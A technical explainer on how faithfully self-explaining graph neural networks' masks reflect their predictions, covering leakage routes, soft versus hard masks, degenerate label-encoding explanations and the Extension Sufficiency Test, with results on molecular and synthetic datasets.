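If replacing an unmarked bromine atom changes a self-explaining network's prediction, information about the bromine must have reached the output by a route that the mask doesn't show. In their study of faithfulness measures, Azzolin and colleagues identify four such routes into the classifier and give a design rule to close each one. They also point out a fifth route, through the extractor, that these rules don't close.

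In the earlier nitrobenzene example, the soft mask gives each nitrogen–oxygen bond a weight of 0.95, the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.80 and each ring bond 0.05. The explanation is the three nitro bonds.

### Four leaks into the classifier

Some classifiers start from the vectors that the extractor computed, which contain information from the whole molecule. In nitrobenzene, the farthest ring atom is four bonds from the nitrogen, so after four layers the nitrogen's vector depends on all nine non-hydrogen atoms. A classifier that receives only the nitro group's vectors can therefore still respond to a change anywhere in the ring. The rule is to give the classifier each atom's raw features instead, such as its element.

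Even an atom's raw features can describe its surroundings. The classifier receives the carbon attached to the nitro group because that carbon is one end of a highlighted bond. The carbon's features may record that it is aromatic, which is enough to distinguish nitrobenzene from nitromethane even though the explanation leaves out the ring. The problem is extreme in SST2, one of the study's datasets, which consists of sentences turned into graphs of words. A language model computed each word's features from the entire sentence.

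Information also leaks through scores above zero. A ring bond with a score of 0.05 carries its messages at 5% strength, but training can give the classifier weights that amplify them twentyfold. Some networks aren't even trained to give low scores. GSAT's penalty pulls scores towards the prior r, as Cai and colleagues also explain, so with r = 0.7 an irrelevant bond may carry its messages at 70% strength. Scores should therefore be hard, with exactly 0 for every bond in the complement.

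Hard scores on bonds still leave all the atoms in place. After the last layer, most networks pool the atoms by adding or averaging their vectors, including those of the five ring carbons that touch no highlighted bond. If the network adds the vectors, the classifier can count the atoms whatever the mask, and on the AIDS dataset that count is enough to make the prediction. The rule here is to pool only the atoms in the explanation.

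Azzolin and colleagues tested a softer version of restricted pooling, which multiplies each atom's final vector by the average score of its bonds. In nitrobenzene, the oxygens get a weight of 0.95, the nitrogen 0.90, the carbon next to it 0.30 and the other five carbons 0.05 each. Those five carbons are 56% of the atoms but have 7% of the total weight. Their weight would be zero only if the scores were also hard.

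Finally, some networks add a virtual node that connects to every atom. A message from the far side of the ring can then reach an oxygen in two steps through this node, without using any bond that the mask controls. The rule is to aggregate locally, so that atoms receive messages only from their neighbours. In the experiments, this meant removing the virtual node.

None of the five networks in the study follows all four rules as a matter of course:

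| Network | Raw features | Hard scores | Restricted pooling | Local aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | yes | no | no | yes |
| RAGE | yes | no | no | yes |
| GSAT | yes | no | no | in some versions |
| LECI | yes | no | no | in some versions |
| CIGA | in some versions | top-k selection | yes | in some versions |

### A leak through the choice of explanation

Suppose a network follows all four rules, and its classifier outputs "mutagenic" only when it receives a nitro group. The extractor selects the nitro group in nitrobenzene. A chemist then attaches a tert-butyl group, a bulky cluster of four carbons, to the far side of the ring. The extractor processes the whole molecule, so the addition may change its scores and make it select a ring bond instead. If it does, the prediction flips because of the tert-butyl group, yet neither explanation includes that group.

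Azzolin and colleagues note that when a change to the rest of the molecule alters the selection, the prediction can change arbitrarily, no matter how well the classifier is isolated from the unselected part. Such changes are plausible because self-consistency tests by Tai and colleagues showed that scores can shift when the surrounding bonds are weakened, though those tests didn't attach new groups.

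A tester can distinguish this route from the other four by changing the ring while keeping the original mask. If the prediction changes, information is leaking into the classifier. If the prediction changes only when the extractor produces a new mask, the information is leaking through the extractor's choice of mask.

GISST's extractor avoids this problem because it ignores a bond's surroundings. For other extractors, Azzolin and colleagues suggest training methods that might make them steadier, such as training on altered copies of each graph. They did not test whether these methods stop the leak.

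### Closing the leaks in practice

They did test the four rules, by adding them to existing networks and measuring accuracy and faithfulness over five seeds. Faithfulness is on a scale from 0 to 100. Because most masks are soft, they tried the top 30%, 60% and 90% of the edges as the explanation and reported the best score. The ± figures show the variation between runs:

| Network | BBBP (molecules): accuracy | BBBP: faithfulness | Motif2 (synthetic): accuracy | Motif2: faithfulness |
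|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 79 | 27 ± 8 | 92 | 61 ± 1 |
| with restricted pooling | 80 | 33 ± 4 | 92 | 63 ± 1 |
| with hard scores | 71 | 31 ± 9 | 53 | 24 ± 5 |
| with both | 73 | 33 ± 2 | 57 | 37 ± 3 |
| RAGE | 82 | 33 ± 4 | 83 | 64 ± 4 |
| with restricted pooling | 84 | 33 ± 5 | 85 | 66 ± 3 |
| with hard scores | 84 | 46 ± 2 | 85 | 65 ± 2 |
| with both | 82 | 43 ± 3 | 83 | 64 ± 4 |
| GISST | 84 | 23 ± 11 | 92 | 53 ± 2 |
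| with restricted pooling | 85 | 27 ± 6 | – | – |
| with hard scores | 83 | 19 ± 7 | – | – |
| with both | 81 | 15 ± 9 | – | – |

(All nodes in Motif2 have the same features, so the changes would have no effect on GISST there.)

RAGE with hard scores is the clearest success on molecules. Its faithfulness on BBBP rose from 33 to 46, well beyond the variation between runs, and its accuracy did not get worse. Restricted pooling raised GSAT's faithfulness from 27 to 33, but this gain is smaller than the spread of its original scores.

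Hard scores cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%. Accuracy on the training graphs was also low, so the network had failed to learn the task. Hard scores are difficult to train because a step from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump, so it provides no information about how to adjust the extractor's scores. The experiment used the usual workaround, which sends the hard mask to the classifier but adjusts the extractor as though the mask had been soft. These adjustments can be wrong, and Azzolin and colleagues recommend more advanced techniques. On BBBP, hard scores lowered GSAT's accuracy to 71%. Always predicting the majority class would do about as well or better, since 76% of the compounds in the dataset belong to it.

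The collapse may depend on the training settings. In a second experiment with different settings, hard scores raised GSAT's accuracy from 75% to 86% on Motif2 graphs with a new type of base, but its faithfulness still fell from 58 to 42.

GISST already used raw features and local aggregation, so with both changes it follows all four rules, and its extractor ignores a bond's surroundings. Deleting bonds outside a hard mask should then have no effect on the prediction. Yet its faithfulness on BBBP fell from 23 to 15, although the variation is large enough that this may be chance. A low score in this table does not prove a leak, because the measure itself could be responsible. If a hard mask keeps half the bonds, none of the top 30%, 60% or 90% matches what the classifier received. Faithfulness also depends on necessity, which is hard to raise when the tester deletes only about one bond.

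Restricted pooling was the most reliable change. On datasets that seemed to have a small explanation, it raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons and left it unchanged in 4. Two of the 10 gains were for CIGA, although the study lists CIGA as already pooling this way. BBBP was the only molecular dataset in these comparisons, and neither of the two gains there exceeded the variation between runs.

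The evidence for the other two rules comes only from synthetic graphs and images. Giving CIGA's classifier raw features raised its faithfulness from 38 to 49 on Motif2 and from 36 to 49 on coloured images of digits. Removing virtual nodes raised LECI's score on the digits by nine points and CIGA's by five, but lowered GSAT's by two.

### When there may be no small explanation

The rules did much worse on LBAPcore, a dataset of molecules from chemical assays. The networks trained on the 311 largest assays and then made predictions for molecules from the 314 smallest. These are the faithfulness scores:

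| Change | LECI | CIGA | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 33 | 40 |
| Restricted pooling | 46 | 9 | 32 |
| Hard scores | 24 | – | 28 |
| Raw features | – | 3 | – |
| Local aggregation | 31 | 34 | 44 |
| All the rules tested on that network | 21 | 23 | 38 |

Accuracy often fell too. It went from 71% to 59% for LECI with all the rules, and from 69% to 49% for CIGA with raw features.

Azzolin and colleagues suspect that activity in these assays depends on the whole molecule. LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same score to every bond, so they had not found a small subgraph to rely on. An ordinary GIN, which has no extractor, predicted the new assays about as well as either, at 70%. If they are right, a rule that confines the classifier to a few bonds must either discard useful information or push the extractor to score every bond equally.

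This is plausible but not established. Judging by GIN's result, LECI and GSAT gained little from their extractors, possibly because they failed to find a small explanation that exists. The faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret, because when bonds have nearly equal scores, picking the top 30% is almost the same as picking bonds at random.

Nearly equal scores are still informative to a chemist, because they show that the network did not single out particular bonds. If it scores every bond at about 0.7, a drawing of its top 30% wrongly suggests that it did.

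### One soft mask or many sampled subgraphs

Soft scores cause a further problem, which concerns what a score of 0.5 means. GSAT's training keeps each bond at random with a probability equal to its score, so 0.5 suggests that the bond belongs to the explanation half the time. On this reading, the network should run its classifier on every possible subgraph and average the predictions, giving more weight to the more probable subgraphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, call this average the subgraph multilinear extension:

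F = Σ g(S) × Π α(b) × Π ( 1 − α(b′) )

The sum runs over all subgraphs S, the first product over the bonds b in S, and the second over the bonds b′ left out of S. Here α is a bond's score and g is the classifier. Nitrobenzene's nine bonds give 512 subgraphs, and each further bond doubles that number. Most networks therefore run the classifier only once, on the soft mask, which gives the prediction for an average subgraph rather than the average of the predictions for all subgraphs.

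The soft mask and sampling can give different results even for a single bond. Suppose a nitrogen–oxygen bond has a score of 0.5, and a network with two layers only adds up messages. A message can travel from the oxygen to the nitrogen and back. The soft mask halves it at each step, so it returns with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With sampling, the bond is present half the time, and the message then returns at full strength. The other half of the time, nothing returns. The average weight is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, twice as much as with the soft mask. After five steps along the same bond, the weight would be about 0.03 with the soft mask and still 0.5 with sampling.

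Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of simple additive network can't match the average if it has more than one layer and some score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof compares a score with its kth power, where k is the number of layers. This comparison corresponds to a message that stays on one bond. For a message that crosses two different bonds, each scored 0.5, both methods give 0.25, because the sampling treats bonds independently. The gap in an additive network therefore comes from messages that reuse a bond, which any message can do by going back across the bond it just crossed.

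Real classifiers are not additive, which creates gaps in other ways. Suppose a classifier outputs "mutagenic" only if the nitrogen receives a total of 2 from its two oxygens, each of which sends 1. If both bonds score 0.5, the soft mask delivers a total of 1, so the output is always "not mutagenic". With sampling, both bonds are present in a quarter of the subgraphs, so the average prediction is a 25% probability of "mutagenic". In Chen and colleagues' experiments with GSAT on MUTAG and the synthetic BA-2Motifs graphs, the gap was smallest for one-layer networks and tended to grow with more layers.

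They conclude that the shortcut makes explanations less faithful, because it gives the extractor misleading feedback during training. This conclusion depends on reading the scores as probabilities. A network that predicts from a soft mask uses each bond at the strength shown, so the mask accurately describes the classifier's input. The scores are misleading only if a chemist assumes a bond scored 0.5 has half the influence of a bond scored 1. The disagreement disappears with hard scores, because only one subgraph then has a probability above zero.

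### Testing the classifier with random masks

To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues introduced counterfactual fidelity, which requires that when the true label probabilities of two graphs differ by at least δ, the network's predictions differ by at least a fixed fraction of δ. They prove that a network close enough to the multilinear extension must satisfy this requirement. But they define "close" to mean that the predictions are close to the true probabilities, so the theorem is about accuracy. If the true probabilities for two molecules are 0.9 and 0.3, and each prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, the predictions must differ by at least 0.4. This is true of any network this accurate, including one that gives no explanation.

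The practical test is more informative about explanations. The tester replaces the mask with random scores that have about the same average and spread, runs the classifier again and measures how far the prediction moves. If the probability of "mutagenic" goes from 0.90 to 0.70, the distance is 0.20. The result is the average distance over many random masks. Higher is better, because a prediction that hardly moves can't depend much on which bonds the extractor marked.

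On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was two to three times lower than that of a network that averages its predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. With other measures of distance, the gap grew to as much as ten times. GSAT's masks on MUTAG match the expected nitro and amino groups almost perfectly, so a mask can mark the expected atoms and still have only a modest effect on the classifier's prediction. Leakage through soft scores would produce this pattern, because a classifier that receives every bond at some strength can often recognise the molecule under any mask.

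The test has limits. It compares separately trained networks, and a network with more extreme probabilities can show larger changes for that reason alone. It also bypasses the extractor, so it can't detect an unstable selection. And it changes the scores of relevant and irrelevant bonds together, so a network could do well by being highly sensitive to the irrelevant ones.

Counterfactual fidelity and sufficiency can also rank designs differently. On Coauthor-Physics, where the task is to label single nodes in a network of researchers, a modified design called GMT-lin scored 16 for counterfactual fidelity, against GSAT's 9. On a separate measure of sufficiency, it scored 70 against GSAT's 86. Both of GMT-lin's results varied widely between runs.

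### What GMT changes

GMT-lin is one of two versions of GMT (Graph Multilinear neT), the remedy Chen and colleagues propose. It applies the mask in only one layer, usually the first, so no message is weakened twice. This deals with the averaging problem but creates another leak. In a three-layer network, messages in the second and third layers travel along every bond at full strength, so even a ring bond with a score of 0 carries information about the ring to the nitro group.

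The other version, GMT-sam, samples up to 200 subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. Every sampled bond is either present or absent, so the classifier trains on hard subgraphs. With 100 samples, one training pass through BA-2Motifs took 6.3 seconds instead of 0.7. Training with many samples also drifts more easily towards a useless solution in which every bond has a score of r, which makes GSAT's penalty zero. In runs without precautions, counterfactual fidelity rose at first and then fell.

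This table gives the AUROC against the expected explanation. The baseline is GSAT, except on SynMol and PLBind, where it is LRI, a related method for atoms positioned in three-dimensional space:

| Data | Baseline | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynMol (molecules) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PLBind (proteins with small molecules) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
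| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-75sp (images) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Spurious-Motif, weaker bias (synthetic) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Spurious-Motif, strong bias (synthetic) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

SynMol is the most useful molecular test, because MUTAG leaves almost no room for improvement. A molecule in SynMol is positive if it contains both a carbonyl group and an unbranched alkane (a simple chain of carbons). GMT-lin did best on SynMol despite masking only one layer. On MolHIV, which has no expected explanation, GMT-sam ranked active molecules above inactive ones slightly better than GSAT did, scoring 77.2 against 76.1.

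Running a classifier on 100 subgraphs for every prediction would be slow, so GMT-sam has a final stage. It freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier that makes a single pass with the scores as weights. The finished network can therefore return to the very shortcut that the theory criticises. Chen and colleagues tried nine variants of this stage, and their results on Spurious-Motif suggest where the gain in accuracy comes from:

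| Network | Accuracy, weaker bias | Accuracy, strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47 | 45 |
| GMT-sam, ordinary soft mask | 48 | 41 |
| GMT-sam, lowest scores set to 0 | 60 | 56 |

With an ordinary soft mask, the new classifier was no more accurate than GSAT, even though the extractor matched the motif better. Setting the lowest scores to exactly 0 raised accuracy by at least 12 points. This applies the hard-score rule to part of the mask after the extractor is trained, which avoids the difficulty of training through hard scores. The same step might also help GSAT and RAGE, but the evidence so far is from synthetic graphs.

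### More varied explanations

*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness of existing designs: they often assume that the deciding subgraph is nearly the same in every graph of a class. In molecules it can vary widely. An aromatic ring, a sulfonamide group or a ring containing elements other than carbon may each produce the same biological activity. In the paper's tests on synthetic graphs built to vary in this way, existing self-explaining networks performed poorly. This suggests another reading of the LBAPcore results: small explanations may exist there but differ too much between molecules for the extractors to learn them.

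Xin and colleagues' network, TopInG, ranks the bonds and rebuilds the graph from the highest-scoring bond to the lowest, tracking when separate pieces join and when rings close. In nitrobenzene, the nitro bonds should come first and form no ring. The ring bonds should follow, with the last one closing the ring. Training rewards this kind of clear difference between the selected part and the rest. The researchers report better predictions and explanations than earlier designs on several benchmarks.

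However, TopInG's final prediction also uses a vector that the network computes from both the selected part and the complement, so information from the complement can reach the classifier directly.

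## Can an explanation encode the answer and hide the reason?

A self-explaining network can mislead even when its classifier receives only the explanation, because the extractor processes the whole molecule and can work out the label itself. It can then pass the label to the classifier through its choice of atoms. For example, if the graphs include hydrogen atoms, the extractor could mark a single carbon in every molecule that has a nitro group and a single hydrogen in every other molecule. The classifier would output "mutagenic" when it receives a carbon and "not mutagenic" when it receives a hydrogen, and its predictions would be as accurate as the extractor's detection of nitro groups. But a chemist who sees one carbon highlighted in nitrobenzene would not learn that the nitro group decided the prediction.

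Azzolin and colleagues devote their 2026 paper to such degenerate explanations, which encode the predicted label but omit the evidence behind it.

### The coloured-node example

RBGV, a synthetic dataset of 5,000 graphs, shows the problem in its purest form. Each graph has a varying number of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that connect to nothing. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label. Yet this network classifies every graph correctly:

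- The extractor selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier outputs "positive" for a violet node, "negative" for a green node, and a probability of 0.5 for anything else.

For example, in a graph with three blue nodes, two red, one violet and one green, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier outputs "positive". If a tester deletes two blue nodes, red outnumbers blue, so the extractor selects the green node and the prediction flips. Neither explanation includes a red or blue node. This is the extreme case of the leak through the choice of explanation, because that choice alone determines the prediction.

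With ordinary message passing, an unconnected node would receive no messages, so its score could not depend on the red and blue nodes. In the experiments by Azzolin and colleagues, each layer also sums the vectors of all nodes and passes the total to every node, so the counts can reach the green and violet ones. The classifier has the same kind of layer, but it first multiplies each node's vector by its score. If the scores are exactly 0 and 1, the total includes only the nodes in the explanation.

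### Earlier cases in text and images

Researchers working on text had met this problem years earlier. In their systems, one network selects a few words from a text, and another predicts the label from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described a failure called degeneration, in which the two networks could learn a code, such as selecting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones.

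One test of whether an explanation can encode the answer used beer reviews. The network that selected words from each review also received a label predicted from the full text. A second network classified 87.0% of the reviews correctly from about eight selected words, compared with 87.1% for a network that read everything. But another network, trained on the words left out, still got 85.8% right, so the selection had missed most of the evidence.

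Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained an existing method called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. From that pixel alone, L2X's classifier identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel can't show which digit an image contains, so its position must have encoded the digit. They then trained a separate classifier on random selections of pixels, so that it couldn't learn the code. It identified only 11.4% of the digits from L2X's selected pixels, while guessing would get about 10%.

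Jethani and colleagues also proved that a selector can omit a feature that only determines which other features matter. Suppose a ring affects toxicity when a molecule contains an acid group, and a side chain affects it when the molecule doesn't. The extractor can mark the ring in molecules with the acid group and the side chain in those without it. The classifier can then tell from the marked part which rule to apply, and the acid group never appears in an explanation.

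### Why the training loss permits degenerate explanations

In the paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues had shown that the ideal training loss is lowest for the smallest explanation from which the classifier gets the right label. Their 2026 theorem shows that this explanation can be irrelevant to the task. It makes four assumptions:

- The graph determines its label, with no random noise.
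- Each class can have its own marker node, and all the marker nodes appear in every graph.
- The extractor is hard. Its scores are 0 and 1, or the prior r and 1 in GSAT.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, some extractor that selects only marker nodes reaches the lowest possible expected loss when paired with a suitable classifier. The theorem covers GSAT, SMGNN, GMT-lin, CAL and LRI.

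The proof adds up the terms of the loss. The extractor selects the marker node of the correct class, and the classifier maps it to the label. Every prediction is then correct and fully confident, so the prediction loss is zero. In SMGNN, one node scores 1 and the others 0, which makes the entropy penalty zero and the size penalty 1/n for a graph with n nodes. In GSAT, nodes that score r add nothing to the penalty, and the selected node adds log(1/r), or 1.20 if r is 0.3. Since an explanation must contain at least one node, neither model's total penalty can be lower.

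CAL also has a term meant to keep label information out of the complement. It trains another classifier to give every class the same probability from the complement alone. But that classifier can do this by ignoring its input, so the red and blue nodes can stay in the complement without penalty.

The graph with three blue nodes and two red ones shows what the loss rewards. Marking all three blue nodes would be informative, because three blue nodes outnumber two red ones whatever else a tester deletes. Before multiplication by their weights in the loss, the penalties are:

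| Explanation | SMGNN's size penalty | GSAT's penalty (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Violet node | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1.20 |
| One blue node | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1.20 |
| All three blue nodes | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3.61 |

The violet node incurs a smaller penalty than the informative explanation but the same penalty as a single blue node, which at least points to one of the relevant colours. The theorem therefore shows that a degenerate solution can be among the best, but not that it is the only one. It also does not show which solution training reaches. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, during which the extractor and the classifier have to arrive at the same code.

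The assumption about marker nodes is less restrictive for molecules than it may seem, because all organic molecules contain carbon and most contain hydrogen. Azzolin and colleagues also proved a version in which the markers can be small groups of atoms that differ between molecules. Each class has its own collection of groups, and every molecule must contain at least one from its class's collection. If the expected explanation is at least as large as any of these groups, marking the uninformative group instead never gives a higher loss. For example, if the expected explanation is a nitro group, which has three atoms, a single carbon is small enough to be the marker.

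Symmetry can make this harder, however. The six carbons of benzene are equivalent, so ordinary message passing gives them identical vectors and the extractor must give them identical scores. It therefore can't mark just one, and marking all six incurs a larger penalty.

### Which tests detect a false explanation?

Most faithfulness metrics allow only one kind of alteration, and a degenerate explanation can survive it. In the table below, the green node explains a negative graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, and the violet node explains a positive graph with the numbers reversed. "Accepted" means that the test finds no fault:

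| Alteration | Green node | Violet node |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything outside the explanation | accepted | rejected |
| Delete only edges outside the explanation | accepted | accepted |
| Swap in the rest of another graph with the same label | accepted | accepted |
| Delete the explanation | accepted | accepted |

Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction because the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. Swapping also preserves the prediction, since the new red and blue nodes come from a graph of the same class. When the green node is alone, the prediction stays the same because the red and blue counts are both zero, and a tie counts as negative.

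In the last row, the tester deletes the green node, so the classifier receives neither of its two signals and outputs 0.5. The green node is therefore necessary to the classifier, even though the network did not use it to work out the label. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity metrics are unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations.

They propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation R and tries any combination of the other nodes and edges of the graph G:

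EST(R, G) = max d( f(G), f(G′) ), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

Here f is the whole network, including the extractor, and d measures the change in its output. A score of 0 means no tested deletion changes the prediction. EST takes the largest change instead of the average, so one deletion that changes the prediction raises the score even if many others have no effect.

When the explanation is only the violet node, there are 32 ways to keep or delete the three blue nodes and two red ones. In 16 of them, blue no longer outnumbers red. If the green node is still present in those cases, the probability of "positive" falls from 1 to 0. With d as the change in that probability, EST is 1, the worst possible score. An explanation with the violet node and all three blue nodes would score 0, because no deletion elsewhere could change the prediction.

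In theory, an EST that tries every combination of the other parts accepts all prime implicant explanations, because they keep the label whichever of those parts are restored. It rejects any minimal explanation that isn't also a prime implicant. For example, the green node alone gives the right label, but the label changes when the tester restores two blue nodes and no red ones.

### The metrics on known-false explanations

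People can also deliberately make self-explaining networks give false explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used such explanations to test metrics, because a good metric should reject them. The table gives the percentage that each metric rejected, as a range over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. SST2P is the sentence-graph dataset SST2 with one comma and one full stop added to each sentence. MUTAG here is the larger version, with 4,337 molecules.

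| Metric | MUTAG (molecules) | Digits (images) | SST2P (text) | RBGV (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | 21–70 | 65–93 | 8–51 | 12–32 |
| Robust fidelity minus | 70–75 | 99 | 4–14 | 0–11 |
| Sufficiency with swaps | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 0–3 |
| Fidelity plus | 4–5 | 38–58 | 9–44 | 15–27 |
| Robust fidelity plus | 61–65 | 61–75 | – | – |
| Necessity with a fixed number of deletions | 53–57 | 44–55 | – | – |
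| Counterfactual fidelity | 55–69 | 91–95 | 23–42 | 5–50 |
| EST | 94–97 | 100 | 49–62 | 48–49 |

For metrics that sample alterations, the tester tried up to 50 per graph. An explanation failed a sufficiency metric if any alteration changed the prediction, and failed a necessity metric if any alteration left the prediction unchanged. A nearly undecided output, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, counted as a change.

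Fidelity plus almost completely failed to detect the false explanations for the molecules. These explanations were hydrogens for mutagenic molecules and carbons for non-mutagenic ones, though neither element indicates mutagenicity by itself. Deleting all the hydrogens or carbons badly damages a molecule and removes the classifier's signal, so the prediction nearly always changes and the explanation looks necessary.

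The swap test rejected slightly more false explanations than EST on MUTAG, but a test could reach 99% by rejecting every explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore also tested the sufficiency metrics and counterfactual fidelity on explanations that contain all the relevant information. For RBGV, these explanations marked every node of the more common colour (red in a tie), and for the digits, they marked the digit and the patches around it. EST rejected about 1% of these explanations on RBGV and 1% to 7% on the digits. The swap test rejected 76% to 93% on RBGV and 35% to 86% on the digits.

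Some of the swap test's rejections are defensible. Suppose the explanation marks all three blue nodes in a small positive graph, and the swap brings in 40 red nodes from a larger one. The true label then becomes negative. Whether the explanation has failed depends on whether a fair test may add nodes, and EST never adds any.

Another experiment used digit images modified so that coloured patches in two corners also revealed the digit. GSAT and SMGNN marked the digit and its surroundings almost perfectly in their explanations, but both relied on the patches. When the researchers swapped the colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell from about 100% to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. EST rejected 54% of GSAT's explanations and 51% of SMGNN's, while robust fidelity minus rejected 16% of GSAT's and none of SMGNN's. Although this experiment used images, a molecular mask that matches a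 planted motif could hide a dependence on other atoms in the same way.

### Why EST misses half the false explanations on RBGV

EST can't try every combination in a large graph, so it samples. In each of 50 attempts, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges outside the explanation. This sampling finds some dependencies much more easily than others.

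Random deletion removes blue and red nodes at the same rate, so it usually preserves a large majority. With three blue nodes and two red ones, half of all attempts reverse the prediction, and 50 attempts are almost certain to include one that does. With 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, about 3% of attempts eliminate the blue majority, so 50 attempts expose the false explanation about 76% of the time. The explanation is just as false with 80 blue nodes and 20 red ones, but fewer than one attempt in a billion eliminates the blue majority.

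This probably explains much of the roughly 49% rejection rate on RBGV. Allowing more attempts raised it to about 65% for GSAT, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%. A search that deleted mostly one colour would work far better here, but a tester who doesn't know the network's rule can't know what to delete.

### What ordinary training produced

The theorem leaves open whether degenerate explanations arise without any deliberate effort. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their usual losses, choosing settings that favoured small explanations while trying to preserve accuracy. DIR failed to learn the digits and MUTAG under these settings, so the table omits it there. The last column describes examples, most of them from a single run:

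| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | mostly individual carbons and nitrogens |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | mostly individual carbons and hydrogens |
| RBGV (synthetic) | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | one red or one blue node |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet for negatives, nothing for positives |
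| | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | violet for one class, a blue node for the other |
| Digits (images) | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit and some background |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| SST2P (text) | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |
| | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation and common words |

SMGNN's and DIR's results on RBGV are the clearest cases, because the rule behind the labels is known and does not involve the green or violet nodes. SMGNN encoded the positive class by marking nothing, which the theorem's last assumption rules out. The theorem does not cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes instead of penalizing each node it keeps. With that share set to 1%, DIR still encoded a class in the violet node.

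GSAT's explanations on RBGV are not degenerate in the same sense, because a single blue node does point to a relevant colour. But the explanation leaves out the comparison with red, and deleting enough other blue nodes reverses the prediction. EST rejects both kinds of explanation, so a high rejection rate doesn't show which kind a network produces.

A low rejection rate can also mislead. Three of the ten pairs of network and dataset had almost no rejections. The explanations looked sensible in two of them, but in the third, GSAT scored every word close to 1 and marked the whole sentence. That explanation passes EST automatically because nothing is left to delete. By design, EST can detect missing evidence but not superfluous atoms.

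### How strong is the evidence from molecules?

On MUTAG, GSAT and SMGNN predicted well, yet EST rejected most of their explanations. The marked atoms also look suspicious, because carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen are weak evidence about mutagenicity on their own, and SMGNN's examples sometimes show the same explanation for opposite labels. Fidelity minus, which tries only one alteration per molecule, also rejected 51% of GSAT's explanations and 62% of SMGNN's, so the result doesn't depend entirely on EST.

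But leakage through soft scores would also produce these rejections, so they don't establish that the extractors signalled the label through a code. GSAT's prior was 0.7 and the explanation included only atoms that scored above 0.9, so the unmarked atoms may still have influenced the classifier directly. Deleting them could then change the prediction even if the marked atoms carried no signal. SMGNN's scores on MUTAG had collapsed towards low values, and the researchers stretched them to run from 0 to 1 before applying a threshold of 0.5, so this adjustment partly determined which atoms its explanations included.

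EST may also raise false alarms on molecules. It deletes about half of the unmarked atoms and then about half of the remaining unmarked bonds, which leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. It also takes the largest change over 50 attempts, which makes false alarms more likely. If these deletions reverse a network's prediction in 2% of attempts, for reasons unrelated to the explanation, the chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, which is about the rate for GSAT.

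Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms in order to catch false explanations, and they found few false alarms when they checked informative explanations. However, they checked only RBGV and the digits. Deleting a node from an RBGV graph gives another valid graph, whose correct label anyone can find by counting, whereas deleting half the atoms of a molecule seldom gives another molecule.

SMGNN's size and entropy penalties on MUTAG were 100 times stronger than in the paper's standard training, which may have pushed it towards uninformative explanations. GSAT used its standard settings, so its 64.5% is better evidence of what a chemist might see in practice. Many of these explanations probably leave out atoms that the prediction depends on, but it is not known how many are degenerate.

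### Can a different training method prevent the code?

Yu, Chang and colleagues added a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words, and trained the selecting network to make those predictions less accurate. On the beer reviews, this cut the third network's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the main prediction's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. In the coloured-node example, the same method would penalise an extractor that marks only the violet node, because the label can be predicted perfectly from the remaining red and blue nodes. CAL's extra term does not have this effect, because CAL never trains a network to predict the label from the unselected part of the graph.

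The drawback is that the extractor must then mark everything that predicts the label, whether or not the classifier needs it. In the earlier example where a nitro group and a bromine atom always occur together, the extractor would have to mark both. Azzolin and colleagues warn of such redundant explanations. They also doubt that the method is enough to prevent degeneracy, because DIR has a similar safeguard but still marked punctuation.

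Jethani and colleagues instead trained the classifier on random selections, independently of the selector, so that the two could not develop a code. On the digits, accuracy fell from 96.0% with L2X to 93.8%, but their separate test classifier identified 86.7% of the digits from the selected pixels, up from 11.4% with L2X.

This is harder to do with graphs. In an image, a special value can mark a hidden pixel, but a deleted node may leave no trace. If random deletion removes two blue nodes from a graph with three blue and two red, the result looks exactly like an intact negative graph, yet its training label is still "positive". The same happens when random deletion removes the nitro group from a mutagenic molecule, and the classifier then learns from contradictory examples.

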